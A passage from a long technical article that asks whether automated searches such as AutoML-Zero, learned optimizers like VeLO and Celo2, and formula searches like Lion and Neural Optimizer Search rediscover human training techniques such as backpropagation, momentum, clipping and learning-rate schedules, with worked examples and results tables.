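| v2 = s2 * v3 | −ηδh, the change in w₂ | H(s) instead of h |
| v3 = v2 * v4 | −ηδ w₂ ⊙ H(s) | exact |
| m0 = outer(v3, v0) | the above times xᵀ, the change in W₁ | exact |
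| m1 = m1 + m0 | new W₁ | exact |
| v4 = v2 + v4 | new w₂ | follows from the change above |

The program gets the first-layer update, the hard part of backpropagation, exactly right, but its second-layer update is approximate. It uses H(s) where the textbook rule has h, so it changes the weights of all active units by the same amount. In the first section's worked example, where h = 1.5 and η = 0.05, the textbook rule moved the first weight from 2 to 1.925. The evolved rule moves it to 1.95. The output then becomes 1.95 instead of 1.925, which happens to be slightly closer to the right answer of 2. In general, the approximation is harmless if the steps are small, because h is positive exactly where H(s) is 1. Every weight therefore moves in the right direction, and only the size of the change differs.

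The shortcut also saves an instruction, because the program computes the product of the error and the slope once and uses it for both layers. A textbook version of Learn takes nine instructions, the number the experiment allowed, while the printed program takes eight.

People had built a good deal of their own knowledge into the search. It could use only 14 operations (three in Setup, three in Predict and eight in Learn), all of which appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. Predict had a fixed length of three instructions, the number such a network needs. Setup could fill a vector or matrix only with random draws, so random starting weights were almost guaranteed. The data came from the same kind of network that the search was meant to find. Real and colleagues acknowledge that this data and the chosen operations favour known algorithms.

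The introduction to the AutoML-Zero paper says this search started from empty programs, but the supplement says it started from random programs of fixed length. The difference matters little to whether the search relied on human know-how, since random instructions contain no training rule, but fixing the length did give away the length of the answer.

The search space was still large. Programs in the experiment had four scalar, eight vector and two matrix slots. Counting every choice of operation and slots, there are 896 possible instructions for Predict and 1,608 for Learn. Three Predict instructions and nine Learn instructions therefore allow 896³ × 1,608⁹, or about 5 × 10³⁷, combinations. Many of these are equivalent, but no search could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

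This is stronger evidence than the genetic programming of the 1990s gave. Radi and Poli's program was given the weighted sum of errors from the layer above, while here the search had to build the equivalent product itself. However, it assembled backpropagation from operations that people had chosen with backpropagation in mind. How reliably it can do this is unclear, since the paper reports a single experiment and no success rate.

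### The search from empty programs

The second experiment removed most of these hints. Predict and Learn could each use 58 operations, with up to 21 instructions in Predict and 45 in Learn, and every program began empty. Each task was to tell two classes of picture apart, such as cats and trucks. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. To reduce the computation needed, Real and colleagues multiplied each picture by a random matrix, which compressed the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture to between 8 and 256. They used 36 of the 45 possible pairs of classes for the search and the other nine to choose among the results.

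A search ran on 10,000 processes for five days. Real and colleagues estimate that a single experiment evaluated a trillion programs.

The techniques appeared in an order that fits the idea of stepping stones. Real and colleagues report that the first useful programs were linear models with fixed weights. A flawed form of gradient descent came next, and later mutations repaired it. For example, one intermediate program printed in the paper computes the error as the right answer minus 0.77 times the prediction. When the right answer and the prediction are both 1, the error should be zero, but the program gets 0.23 and keeps changing its weights. This rule trains poorly, but it is better than no training rule, so it survived long enough to be improved.

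Thirteen of 20 such searches produced a program that did better on the nine unseen pairs than a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. Real and colleagues then tuned the best program's constants and tested it on full-size pictures. They tuned the two human designs with the same total compute they had spent finding and tuning the evolved program.

| Accuracy in telling two classes apart | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
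|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

The winning program isn't a neural network in the usual sense. It draws a list of random numbers u and computes

a = x + u, b = x − u, output = aᵀWb

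This is a bilinear model. Without the noise, it has a weight for every pair of inputs and adds up terms such as w₁₂x₁x₂. A plain linear model can't solve exclusive-or, but if the inputs are coded as +1 and −1, the product x₁x₂ alone solves it.

The training rule changes the weight for inputs i and j in proportion to the error times aᵢ times bⱼ. This is the delta rule again, with the product of two inputs in place of a single input. The model has only one matrix of weights, so there is no earlier layer to propagate the error back to. The winning program of the broad search therefore contains gradient descent but not multi-layer backpropagation.

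Real and colleagues nevertheless write, in a summary for general readers, that their method rediscovered two-layer networks with backpropagation from small image problems, but the program they print as evidence comes from the teacher experiment. Backpropagation may also have appeared in the reduced image searches mentioned above, which were again limited to the operations of a two-layer network and beat such a network in about half the runs, but the paper prints none of the programs from those searches.

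The broad search did find several tricks, and Real and colleagues tested each by removing it, tuning the constants again and measuring the loss in accuracy:

- **Weight accumulation** was worth 4.11 percentage points. The program adds up the weights from all training steps and predicts with the sum. A sum is the average times the number of steps, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which class wins, so this is weight averaging in effect.
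- **The bilinear form** was worth 1.46 points.
- **Gradient normalisation** was worth 1.20 points.
- **Noise on the inputs** was worth 0.16 points.

At the end of Predict, the program overwrites its working weights with the accumulated ones, and Learn restores the working weights at the start of the next step. The evaluator never runs Learn during the final test, so the accumulated weights stay in place. Nobody had built into the search the idea that a model may use different weights for training and testing. Averaging can also substitute for learning-rate decay, which this program lacks.

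The other two tricks, gradient normalization and input noise, match human practice less closely. The paper describes the gradient as scaled to length one, but the printed code divides only by an estimate of the length of the input part. The length of the step therefore stays close to the size of the error and still shrinks as the predictions improve. Real and colleagues suspect that the noise prevents overfitting. But the random numbers lie between about 0 and 0.67 and average about 0.34, so they also add single-input terms to a model that otherwise sums only over pairs of inputs. These terms may explain part of the noise's small benefit.

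Weight averaging is the clearest rediscovery of the four by the definition used here. It does the same job as the human method, accuracy falls sharply without it, and neither the operations nor the starting programs contained it.

### Editing and retuning by hand

The search did not produce a readable program that worked at full size. Its raw output contained many useless lines, which software removed. Real and colleagues then looked for interesting passages and removed them one at a time to see whether accuracy fell. Where it did, they also inserted the passage into simpler programs to see whether it helped there. They tested six passages of the winning program this way, and two proved useless. One deleted line replaced the error with its sine. The two are nearly equal for small errors, but the sine of 1 is 0.84, so the deletion changed the program's behaviour slightly, without a significant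 effect on accuracy.

Moving to larger images caused more trouble. Evolved programs sometimes computed a number such as the learning rate from another quantity that happened to have the right size on the small tasks, in one case the length of a vector. That length changes on larger inputs, which changes the learning rate and can make accuracy collapse. Tuning the program's constants can't fix this, because the learning rate is not one of them. Real and colleagues read the code, found such lines and replaced them with tunable constants.

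The winning program seems to have needed the same treatment. In the raw code, one factor that scales the working weights comes from the spread of those weights, but in the edited version it is a constant, 0.0018. The paper says the program had three constants to tune, which fits only the edited version, so the 84.06 per cent result probably belongs to that version. The search found the structure, but someone who knew what a learning rate is helped it work on full-size pictures.

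A system without that knowledge might still get past this obstacle by replacing each computed scalar in turn with a constant, tuning the result and keeping the changes that help. The longest programs had fewer than 90 instructions, so the number of replacements would be manageable, though each would need separate tuning on larger data. Real and colleagues suggested automating this step but did not do so.

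### Adapting a working network

The third experiment tested whether the search would respond to training conditions. To save time, the search started from a two-layer network already trained by backpropagation. Real and colleagues say this was the evolved network from the teacher experiment. But the raw programs from the third experiment use the exact second-layer update, and two of them share a memory layout that differs from the evolved network's, so the search may have started from a textbook version of the same design. Either way, the search was given backpropagation at the start, so the experiment can only be evidence for what the search added.

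In one set of 30 runs, programs trained on only 80 examples, going through them 100 times. In 8 of these runs, the search added random noise to the hidden units just before the ReLU, a known technique called noisy ReLU. The noise averages −0.5, so it often pushes a weakly active unit below zero and switches it off, much as dropout does. The technique never appeared in 30 control runs with 800 examples, where memorising is less of a risk.

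Other runs had 800 examples but only ten passes through them. Learning-rate decay appeared in all 30 of these, against 3 of 30 when the programs had 100 passes. In the example that the paper prints, the learning rate starts at 0.37, and after every training example the program replaces it with its own arctangent. For a small number η, the arctangent is about η − η³/3, so the rate shrinks a little each time. After t steps it is roughly

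1 / √(1/0.37² + 2t/3)

which gives 0.043 after one pass through the data and 0.014 after ten. Real and colleagues call the curve nearly exponential, but by this formula it falls with the inverse square root of the number of steps, steeply at first and then more and more slowly.

Learning-rate decay counts as a rediscovery despite the warm start, because the starting network had a constant rate. It was easy to find, since the network already kept its learning rate in a memory slot and one inserted line was enough to make it decay. The search needed no intermediate steps. In control runs with ten times as many training passes, the same search from the same start mostly produced programs without decay, which shows that whether a trick appears depends strongly on how programs are scored.

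A third set of runs used all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The search made the learning rate depend on the average of the weights in 24 of these 30 runs, but in none of 30 runs with two classes. Real and colleagues don't know why this helps. It isn't a standard trick, but someone who didn't know the literature would have no reason to find it stranger than learning-rate decay.

### What the programs could not contain

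Batch normalisation needs a unit's values over a whole mini-batch, but AutoML-Zero's programs process one example at a time. Convolution, the standard method for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, which the instructions offer no practical way to write. Real and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also note that the language has no loops or reusable functions, so the search would have to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

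A richer language alone would not have led the search to convolution, because convolution would have had no scoring advantage on the proxy tasks. Convolution uses relationships between neighbouring pixels, but the tasks multiplied each picture by a random matrix, which mixes all of its pixels and removes those relationships.

The language could express several other tricks. Momentum needs only a matrix slot for the velocity, a multiplication and an addition. Warm-up, gradient clipping and layer normalisation take only a few lines each. Real and colleagues do not report finding any of them, most likely because small models on small tasks train well enough without them, though the searches may also have missed them by chance.

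### Later extensions

Real and colleagues called their work preliminary and wrote that they had yet to evolve a fundamentally new algorithm. Later papers mostly made the search faster or applied it elsewhere. In *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning*, Gillard, Jonany and colleagues (2023) reran the broad search with and without duplicate detection at equal compute. Duplicate detection made the search faster, and the final programs were at least as good on unseen data. Gillard's team, which included Real, says the 2020 paper credited the technique with better results without controlling for overfitting.

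Co-Reyes and colleagues trained a neural network during the search to predict which of two programs would score higher, so that bad candidates could be discarded without testing. If the network predicted that a mutated copy would score below its parent, the search discarded the copy and tried again. In a search for optimizers, this method needed 10,000 evaluations to match what ordinary evolution reached in 37,000. They did not test it on AutoML-Zero's search space, and the optimizer search began from AdamW, so the gain for searches from scratch is unknown. A 3.7-fold reduction is also small when working programs can be as rare as one in 10¹².

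*Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023) added the missing function calls and applied the search to robotics. It let programs evolve up to six functions of their own, each of which runs only if one number is smaller than another. Starting from random programs, the search found controllers that kept a simulated four-legged robot walking after one leg failed. Two kinds of neural network did worse on this task. The experiment shows that a search can build reusable pieces of code, which a deep network would require. But it gives no new evidence about training tricks, because the programs control the robot directly and don't train a network.

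Later work on training methods moved away from starting the search with empty programs. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), which produced Lion, kept regularised evolution and duplicate detection but started its search from AdamW. *RecRSI* (2026) describes a progression from AutoML-Zero's mathematical operations to searches in which a language model writes the candidate programs.

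## Learned optimizers: momentum, clipping and schedules that emerge from training

Unlike AutoML-Zero, which produced its training rules as code, a learned optimizer stores its rule in the weights of a small neural network. This network takes in the gradients of a larger network and outputs changes to that network's weights. Researchers start the optimizer with random weights and adjust them by having it train other networks repeatedly, a process called meta-training. They don't have to specify momentum or clipping in advance, so if the optimizer ends up clipping gradients, the technique seems to have come from the search. But researchers can't identify such techniques by looking at the weights, so they first have to work out what the trained optimizer does.

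### State, update and readout

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, describe human-designed and learned optimizers with the same two equations. Let g be the latest gradient of a single weight w, and let h be what the optimizer remembers about that weight, called its state. Then each step is

h ← F(h, g) (update the state)

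w ← w + r · h (read the change out of the state)

where r is a list of readout weights. Ordinary momentum fits this pattern. Its state is one number, the velocity, with F(h, g) = βh + g and r = −η. A person who designs momentum writes F down. In a learned optimizer, F is a recurrent neural network (one that feeds its own previous state back in), the state is a long list of numbers, and meta-training sets both F and r.

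The optimizer applies the same F and r to every weight of a larger network and keeps a separate state for each weight. An optimizer trained on a network of a few thousand weights can therefore run on one with a billion, though it may not train the larger network well.

Andrychowicz and colleagues established this approach in 2016 in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*. The learned optimizer trains a network for some number of steps, and its score, or meta-loss, is the network's average loss over those steps. Each step depends on the one before, so the whole run can be treated as one very deep network. Backpropagation through it gives the gradient of the meta-loss with respect to the learned optimizer's weights. An ordinary optimizer then uses this gradient to adjust those weights slightly before the next run.

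Over a long run, this gradient can fade or blow up, as in a deep network without skip connections, so later work has often used evolution strategies instead. If φ stands for the optimizer's weights and L for the meta-loss, the method adds a random nudge ε to φ, subtracts the same nudge, does a training run with each version and estimates the gradient as the average over many nudges of

ε · (L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)) / 2σ²

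where σ is the typical size of a nudge. Take a single weight with ε = σ = 0.1. If the run with the higher value ends with a meta-loss of 2.0 and the run with the lower value with 2.4, the estimate is 0.1 × (−0.4) / 0.02 = −2, so the weight should go up. Despite the name, no population competes here. The method also needs no derivative of the optimizer, so it would be available to a system that had never heard of backpropagation. The network being trained is another matter, because its gradients are the optimizer's input and somebody has to compute them.

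### Four optimizers and their curves

Maheswaranathan's team, then at Google, trained learned optimizers on four tasks and took the best one from each apart. The gradient was the only input, so the optimizers received no running averages, no step counter and no information about which layer a weight belonged to. The tasks were

- linear regression on random data, where the loss is a simple bowl
- the Rosenbrock function, a standard test with two variables and a curved valley
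- telling apart two crescent-shaped clouds of points, with a network of 8,577 weights
- recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, with a convolutional network of 82,250 weights.

The baselines were momentum, Adam and RMSProp (an older optimizer that divides each gradient by its recent typical size), tuned separately on every task with 2,500 settings drawn at random from a grid. The learned optimizers had a lower average training loss than all three on all four tasks. Meta-training had used this same average as its score, and it rewards speed early in a run. On linear regression, momentum reached a lower loss than the learned optimizers late in training.

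To see what a learned optimizer was doing, researchers froze its state and plotted the weight change against the gradient. For plain gradient descent, this curve is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Known training techniques change the curve in recognisable ways.

| What happens to the curve | Known trick | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| It shifts up or down with past gradients | momentum | all four tasks |
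| It flattens for large gradients | gradient clipping | strongest on Rosenbrock, hardly used on linear regression |
| Its slope changes over time even without gradients | warm-up and decay | linear regression and MNIST |
| Its slope falls after a run of large gradients | adaptive rates, as in RMSProp | all four, in a different form on MNIST |
| Its slope differs between layers, and between weights and biases | separate rates per layer | MNIST |

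### Momentum from a linear approximation

The match with momentum goes beyond the look of the curve. Suppose the gradient stays at zero. The state then settles at some h*, called a fixed point, where F(h*, 0) = h*. Write u = h − h* for the distance from it. Close to the fixed point, any smooth F is nearly linear, so

u ← J u + a g

Here J is a table that gives the rate at which each number in the new state depends on each number in the old one, and a gives the strength with which the gradient enters each of them. In general J mixes the numbers together. But along certain directions, its eigenvectors, J only multiplies u by a fixed factor, the eigenvalue. Along direction j, with eigenvalue βⱼ, the update is simply

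uⱼ ← βⱼ uⱼ + αⱼ g

which is the momentum equation. If βⱼ is 0.9, a gradient keeps 35 per cent of its influence ten steps later. If βⱼ is 0.5, it keeps a tenth of 1 per cent.

This algebra holds for any smooth recurrent network near a fixed point, trained or not, so the evidence for what training produced is in the values. On the three tasks other than MNIST, the states settled at a single fixed point, and one or two slowly decaying directions accounted for nearly all of the optimizer's behavior. On MNIST, several directions with different decay rates contributed.

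One learned optimizer for linear regression almost completely rediscovered well-tuned momentum. A single direction in its state stood apart from the rest, and that direction's β and learning rate matched the best settings for ordinary momentum, which can be derived algebraically for these problems. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran that direction alone, it behaved almost exactly like the full optimizer. They also tracked β and the learning rate through meta-training and saw them move to the optimum. With more meta-training, the optimizer eventually did better than momentum.

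This is a rediscovery by the definition used here, and a clearer one than anything in Finkelstein and Brum's 2026 symbolic search, whose list of ingredients included velocity. People gave the learned optimizer a gradient and a memory without specifying what the memory should store or for how long.

### Clipping, adaptive rates and schedules

Clipping deserves less credit. A learned optimizer with a single number as its state shows why:

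h ← tanh(0.9h + 0.1g), then w ← w − 0.05h

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1. For small gradients, the update is therefore plain momentum. Starting from h = 0, a gradient of 1 moves the weight by 0.005, while a gradient of 100 moves it by only 0.05, because tanh cannot exceed 1. If a run of large gradients has raised h to 0.9, the slope of the curve around g = 0 is 55 per cent of its starting value. This one-line update produces momentum, clipping and a sort of adaptive rate without any training.

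The optimizers in the study used a gated recurrent unit, a standard design for processing sequences. Its state can't leave the range from −1 to 1 once inside it, so the updates were certain to level off as gradients grew. Meta-training could still set where the leveling began, and that point varied sensibly with the task. On the Rosenbrock function, the gradient has a length of about 1 at typical points on the valley floor and more than 4,000 near one corner of the area where training runs started. A learning rate that suits the valley would produce far too large a step outside it, and on this task the optimizer often operated on the flat part of its update curve. For linear regression, nearly all gradients fell on the straight part.

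Adaptive rates are partly built in for the same reason, although the trained version is more elaborate. When Maheswaranathan's team held the gradient at a constant nonzero value, the state settled at a different fixed point for each value. For large gradients, the update curve was shallow at these points, so the effective learning rate was low. The lowest effective rate on each task was close to the best rate for ordinary momentum. The team suggests that momentum, which uses a single rate for the whole run, needs one low enough for the largest gradients, while the learned optimizer can speed up when gradients are small. On MNIST, the states settled anywhere along a line of fixed points, each with its own slope, so different weights could keep different rates.

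The learned optimizer also developed a learning-rate schedule, although it had no step counter. Its state started away from a fixed point and drifted towards it, even without gradients. The readout ignores the direction of this drift, so the drift did not itself update the weights. It changed only the slope of the curve relating gradients to updates, which is the effective learning rate. On both tasks where this happened, the effective learning rate rose and then fell, like a warm-up followed by decay. The discoveries reported for AutoML-Zero include decay but not warm-up.

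The evidence that this is a rediscovery of warm-up is thin. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi propose falling curvature as the reason for warm-up, but that can't be the reason in linear regression, where the curvature never changes. Either warm-up served a different purpose there, or the rise is a by-product of how the state settles. Removing the rise and rerunning the training would help to decide, but the paper's case for schedules rests on the shape of the curve. Decay is more plausible on MNIST, where noisy gradients give it an obvious purpose.

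The MNIST experiment also produced two findings with no clear interpretation. When gradients were very large, a larger gradient caused a smaller step. This happened with several random seeds, and nobody knows whether it helps. The optimizer also used much lower learning rates for biases (the added constants) than for weights, and higher rates in later layers. It received only the gradients as input, so their size may have determined these rates, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is only a correlation.

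The study offers little evidence about scale. The largest network had 82,250 weights, and each optimizer was tested on new problems of the kind it had trained on. For the crescent task, the data and architecture were the same every time and only the starting weights changed, much as in Chalmers's single-task runs.

### Ten optimizers that trained one another

Human know-how also entered through meta-training, where researchers normally used Adam or another human-designed optimizer to update the learned optimizer's weights. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed this human-designed optimizer in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*.

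In one experiment, ten learned optimizers with random initial weights trained one another, each getting its updates from a randomly chosen member of the group. About every three hours, the program compared two optimizers on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time, it then replaced that trainer with a randomly chosen one. One time in ten, it also picked a new number of training steps between updates at random from 200, 300, 400 and 800. The experiment ran for 10 days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, using up to 120 million core-hours.

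Early on, the optimizers diverged or barely learned, because random networks were being used to improve other random networks. After several days, some matched Adam with one fixed learning rate for all tasks. Progress sped up as better optimizers took over the training, and by the end they beat Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task.

So meta-training can get off the ground without a human-designed optimizer anywhere in the loop. People still supplied a good deal:

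- **The gradients.** Both the networks being trained and the learned optimizers themselves were updated from gradients, which rely on people's knowledge of calculus.
- **The optimizer's architecture.** It followed a design that the same group had published in 2020. The group's later optimizer VeLO took its inputs from that design too, and they include Adam's two running averages. The ten optimizers probably had them as well.
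- **The tasks.** These were a large, varied collection of image and language problems, and their networks had architectures that people had already found to be trainable.
- **The selection scheme.** Population-based training is itself a published method, and it made the process both faster and more stable.

The comparison with Adam also used the same distribution of tasks as the meta-training. Metz and colleagues do not examine what the winning optimizers compute, so the experiment is good evidence about the searcher but gives no evidence about which tricks re-emerged. Finding that out would require applying the curve analysis from the 2020 study to these optimizers, preferably with the running averages removed.

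### VeLO and its re-evaluation

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) then tried to settle the question of scale by using far more compute. Meta-training ran for about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPUs (chips built for machine learning), or about 4,000 TPU-months. The tasks covered image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and other learned optimizers, with random changes such as lower numerical precision to add variety.

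For each table of weights in the target network, VeLO uses a recurrent network with 512 units to generate the weights of a tiny network from summary statistics. The tiny network, which has two hidden layers of four units, then computes the change to each individual weight. The inputs include Adam's running averages, the training loss, and the fraction of the run completed. These gave VeLO most of momentum, most of Adam's scaling, and the measure of progress that a schedule needs. The digit optimizer of 2020 had to track its progress through a drifting state.

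Without any tuning, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks. It was more than four times as fast on about half the tasks, and more than sixteen times as fast on 14 per cent. It also usually beat a version of AdamW with 1,000 settings tried per task. However, the models were chosen to be small enough for a single chip to train in under an hour, and Metz and colleagues describe the tasks as similar to those in meta-training.

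*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), by a group mostly at the University of Edinburgh, checked the claims on larger and less familiar problems. The four workloads, from the industry benchmark MLCommons, involved photographs, medical scans, molecules and advertising clicks. The group ran the competing optimizers on default settings, without tuning.

The claim that VeLO needs no tuning did not hold up well. The user must specify the number of training steps in advance, as with Adam's schedule, and this setting can determine whether VeLO reaches the training target. With the full number, VeLO reached the target within the time limit on the molecule task but not on advertising clicks. With three quarters of that number, the results were reversed.

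It was not consistently better either. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on one workload of the four, the molecules, and the lowest validation loss on one, the photographs. The benchmark also gives a speed score, on which 1 means that an optimizer was always the fastest to reach the target:

| Speed score by clock time | Training target | Validation target |
|---|---|---|
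| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW, a variant of AdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told three quarters of the steps | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.00 | 0.00 |

VeLO did best on the validation targets, which are what most users care about. Rezk and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. On several of these workloads, pushing the training loss too low hurts validation performance, so a slower optimizer gains the benefit of stopping early. This explanation may well be right, but it was made after the fact, and there were only four workloads. The re-evaluation does establish that VeLO's enormous advantage on small tasks shrank or vanished on larger ones, as measured by the objective it was trained on.

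### Celo2 and the human part of its update

In February 2026, an optimizer that took far less compute to meta-train seemed to overturn this picture. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report meta-training an optimizer for 4.5 GPU-hours on four image tasks, with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than anything in meta-training, and did better than both AdamW and VeLO. They say VeLO fails to generalise to models beyond 600 million weights. On ImageNet photographs, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, in a run 25 times longer than any in its meta-training.

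The update itself shows where much of this robustness comes from. At every step, Celo2 does the following:

1. It updates three running averages of the gradient, with different rates of decay, and one of the squared gradient.
2. A small network with two layers of eight units combines these and a few other quantities into a proposed change for each weight.
3. A procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration evens out the proposed change to each table of weights.
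4. The program divides the result by its root mean square, so that every step has the same overall size.
5. It multiplies by a learning rate that the user has tuned, with warm-up over the first 5 per cent of the run and cosine decay after that, and applies weight decay as in AdamW.

Biases and other parameters that don't form a table skip all this and get their updates from AdamW.

Only the small network in step 2 comes from meta-training. Step 3 comes from Muon, an optimizer that people designed in 2024. A table of changes usually alters the network much more in a few directions than in the rest. For example, a 2-by-2 table with 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere would change the network a hundred times as much in one direction as in the other. Step 3 makes both diagonal entries roughly 1, so the network changes about as much in rare but useful directions as in the others.

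Moudgil and colleagues measured how much some of the other choices matter, using a language model with 30 million weights and a simpler version of Celo2, without step 3 and without AdamW. Lower is better:

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 3.812 |
| Step not scaled to a fixed size | 3.961 |
| Extra output that sets the size of each step | 3.900 |
| Four units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
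| No random rescaling of the small tasks | 4.417 |

People made each of these choices by comparing how variants affected the loss of a language model and keeping what worked. That model was thousands of times larger than those used in meta-training, which involved only tiny images. The 4.5 hours cover one meta-training run and exclude this manual search.

The comparison with Muon best isolates what the learned part of Celo2 contributes. In one test on a model with 124 million weights, the two optimizers differed only in that Muon evens out ordinary momentum, while Celo2 evens out the update its small network produces. Celo2 had the lower validation loss for most of the run, though Moudgil and colleagues call the two competitive. Only that gap can be credited to meta-training, because ordinary momentum gives most of the same performance without a learned network.

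Their earlier optimizer, Celo, learned its own learning-rate schedule along with the update rule, and they blame the learned schedule for Celo's failure on large tasks. Letting the user set the learning rate instead made the new optimizer work on them. So a schedule can emerge in small networks, as the 2020 study found, and still be wrong for large ones, where people need it.

### A human optimizer as teacher

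*Celo2* avoided human optimizers in one respect, because its learned network never had to copy them. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a method that does involve copying them. It addresses a different problem, which is that learned optimizers tend to go wrong late in long runs. Meta-training normally restarts every run from fresh random weights, so it spends much of its time on early steps that the optimizer has already mastered. The new method saves the state of a run at its lowest loss, just before training stalls or breaks down, and starts four out of five new runs from a saved state.

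On its own this made meta-training unstable, because a beginner now faced the hardest part first. They therefore added a teacher, either AdamW or Muon. At each step, teacher and learner both propose a change, and the network moves by

(1 − α) · teacher's change + α · learner's change

with α rising from 0 to 1 over meta-training. The learner's score shifts in the same way, from how well it copies the teacher to how low the training loss gets. Agreement in direction counts for 70 per cent of the copying score and agreement in size for 30. Halfway through, the network moves by the average of the two proposals, and by the end the learner is on its own.

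This meta-training method takes less than 7 GPU-hours. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of an image model trained with a simple learned optimizer from 32.1 to 75.2 per cent, compared with 74.0 for AdamW. Applied to Celo2's design, it produced an optimizer that beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million weights, but Muon was again best at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong human designs do.

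Training a learned optimizer to imitate a human-designed one first is a sensible way to build optimizers, but it provides very little evidence about rediscovery. If the learned optimizer turned out to contain momentum, we would have to assume it came from the teacher. The meta-training also used AdamW. Still, it is telling that five years after ten randomly initialized optimizers had trained one another, researchers who wanted performance on a small budget went back to using human designs.

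### Recombining past gradients

The newest of these optimizers, from October 2026, builds the human idea into the form of the update instead. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, keep averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time: the latest gradient, the two before it, the four before those, and so on. A network with 37,389 weights looks at these averages and decides how much each one should count. The change in the weights is then

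−(α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α₆S₆)

where the S are the averages and the α are the network's coefficients, none of them negative. Six averages reach back 63 steps.

One setting of those six coefficients very closely approximates momentum. With the usual γ = 0.9, the shares of the six stretches, from newest to oldest, are 10, 17, 25, 27, 17 and 4 per cent. Unlike momentum, the optimizer can vary these shares from step to step and from one group of weights to another, but every rule it can learn is still related to momentum. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each, using Adam with gradient clipping.

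In these tests on small language models, the learned optimizer beat Adam only when Adam still trained the embeddings (the table that turns words into numbers) and the output layer. With that split, a BERT-type model reached a validation loss of 3.463, against 3.810 for Adam alone. When the learned optimizer updated everything, the loss was 3.889, against 3.815 for Adam. A small GPT model showed the same pattern, with losses of 4.250 for the split and 4.299 for the learned optimizer alone, against 4.268 for Adam. Adam ran at its default learning rate throughout. Choi and colleagues say they were testing use without tuning, which is fair, but a tuned Adam with a schedule would be harder to beat. On graph data, the learned optimizer updated all the weights and averaged 76.5 per cent accuracy, against 73.8 for Adam.

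### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

All of these optimizers take the loss as given. In reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards, choosing the loss is much of the difficulty, because no one can say what the right action was. Over decades, people have developed rules for this, most of which give the agent's network a target, such as an estimate of future reward.

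*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh et al., Nature, 2025) used meta-training to learn the targets that an agent's outputs should move towards. A population of agents played Atari video games while a separate network produced each agent's targets. Meta-training adjusted this network so that the agents earned more reward. The resulting rule outperformed all existing rules on the Atari benchmark and beat several strong human-designed algorithms on benchmarks not used in its discovery.

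The rule transferred better than VeLO did, perhaps partly because it doesn't set the size of each step itself. Gradient descent still updated the agents' weights, so the method still relied on the practice described in the first section. The result suggests that meta-training can find good rules for what a network should aim at, provided people already know how to train it toward that target.

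## Lion: a search that began from AdamW

Other teams have searched for update rules in the form of formulas or short programs, which people can read and edit more easily than the weights of a learned optimizer. The best-known result is Lion, which researchers at Google and the University of California, Los Angeles published in 2023. Lion did better than AdamW on most of their image tasks, and it keeps one running average per weight where AdamW keeps two. But their search began from a population of AdamW programs, so it tested how far automated search can improve on human practice and could not show whether it would rediscover that practice.

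### Neural Optimizer Search

An earlier Google project searched a smaller space. In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network to write update formulas. The network chose two quantities, a function to apply to each, and an operation to combine the results. It could then use the outcome in another round, for up to four rounds. To score a formula, the program briefly tried seven learning rates and then trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images for five epochs. Reinforcement learning made the recurrent network more likely to write formulas like those that scored well. A search typically took less than a day on 100 processors.

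The list of quantities contained a lot of know-how. It included the gradient, its running average, the signs of both, several learning-rate schedules, and the complete steps of Adam and RMSProp. The network could produce Adam by picking one item and leaving it unchanged.

One combination turned up regularly, the product sign(g) · sign(m), where g is the latest gradient and m its running average. The product is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they don't. It led to two families of rules, whose simplest members are

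PowerSign: w ← w − η · e^(sign(g) · sign(m)) · g

AddSign: w ← w − η · (1 + sign(g) · sign(m)) · g

PowerSign multiplies the plain gradient step by about 2.7 when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and by 0.37 when their signs differ. AddSign doubles the step in the first case and cancels it in the second. People had used the same idea since 1993 in Rprop, an optimizer that lengthens a weight's step while the gradient keeps its sign and shortens it when the sign flips. The search's list of building blocks already included both signs, so at most it rediscovered a use for them.

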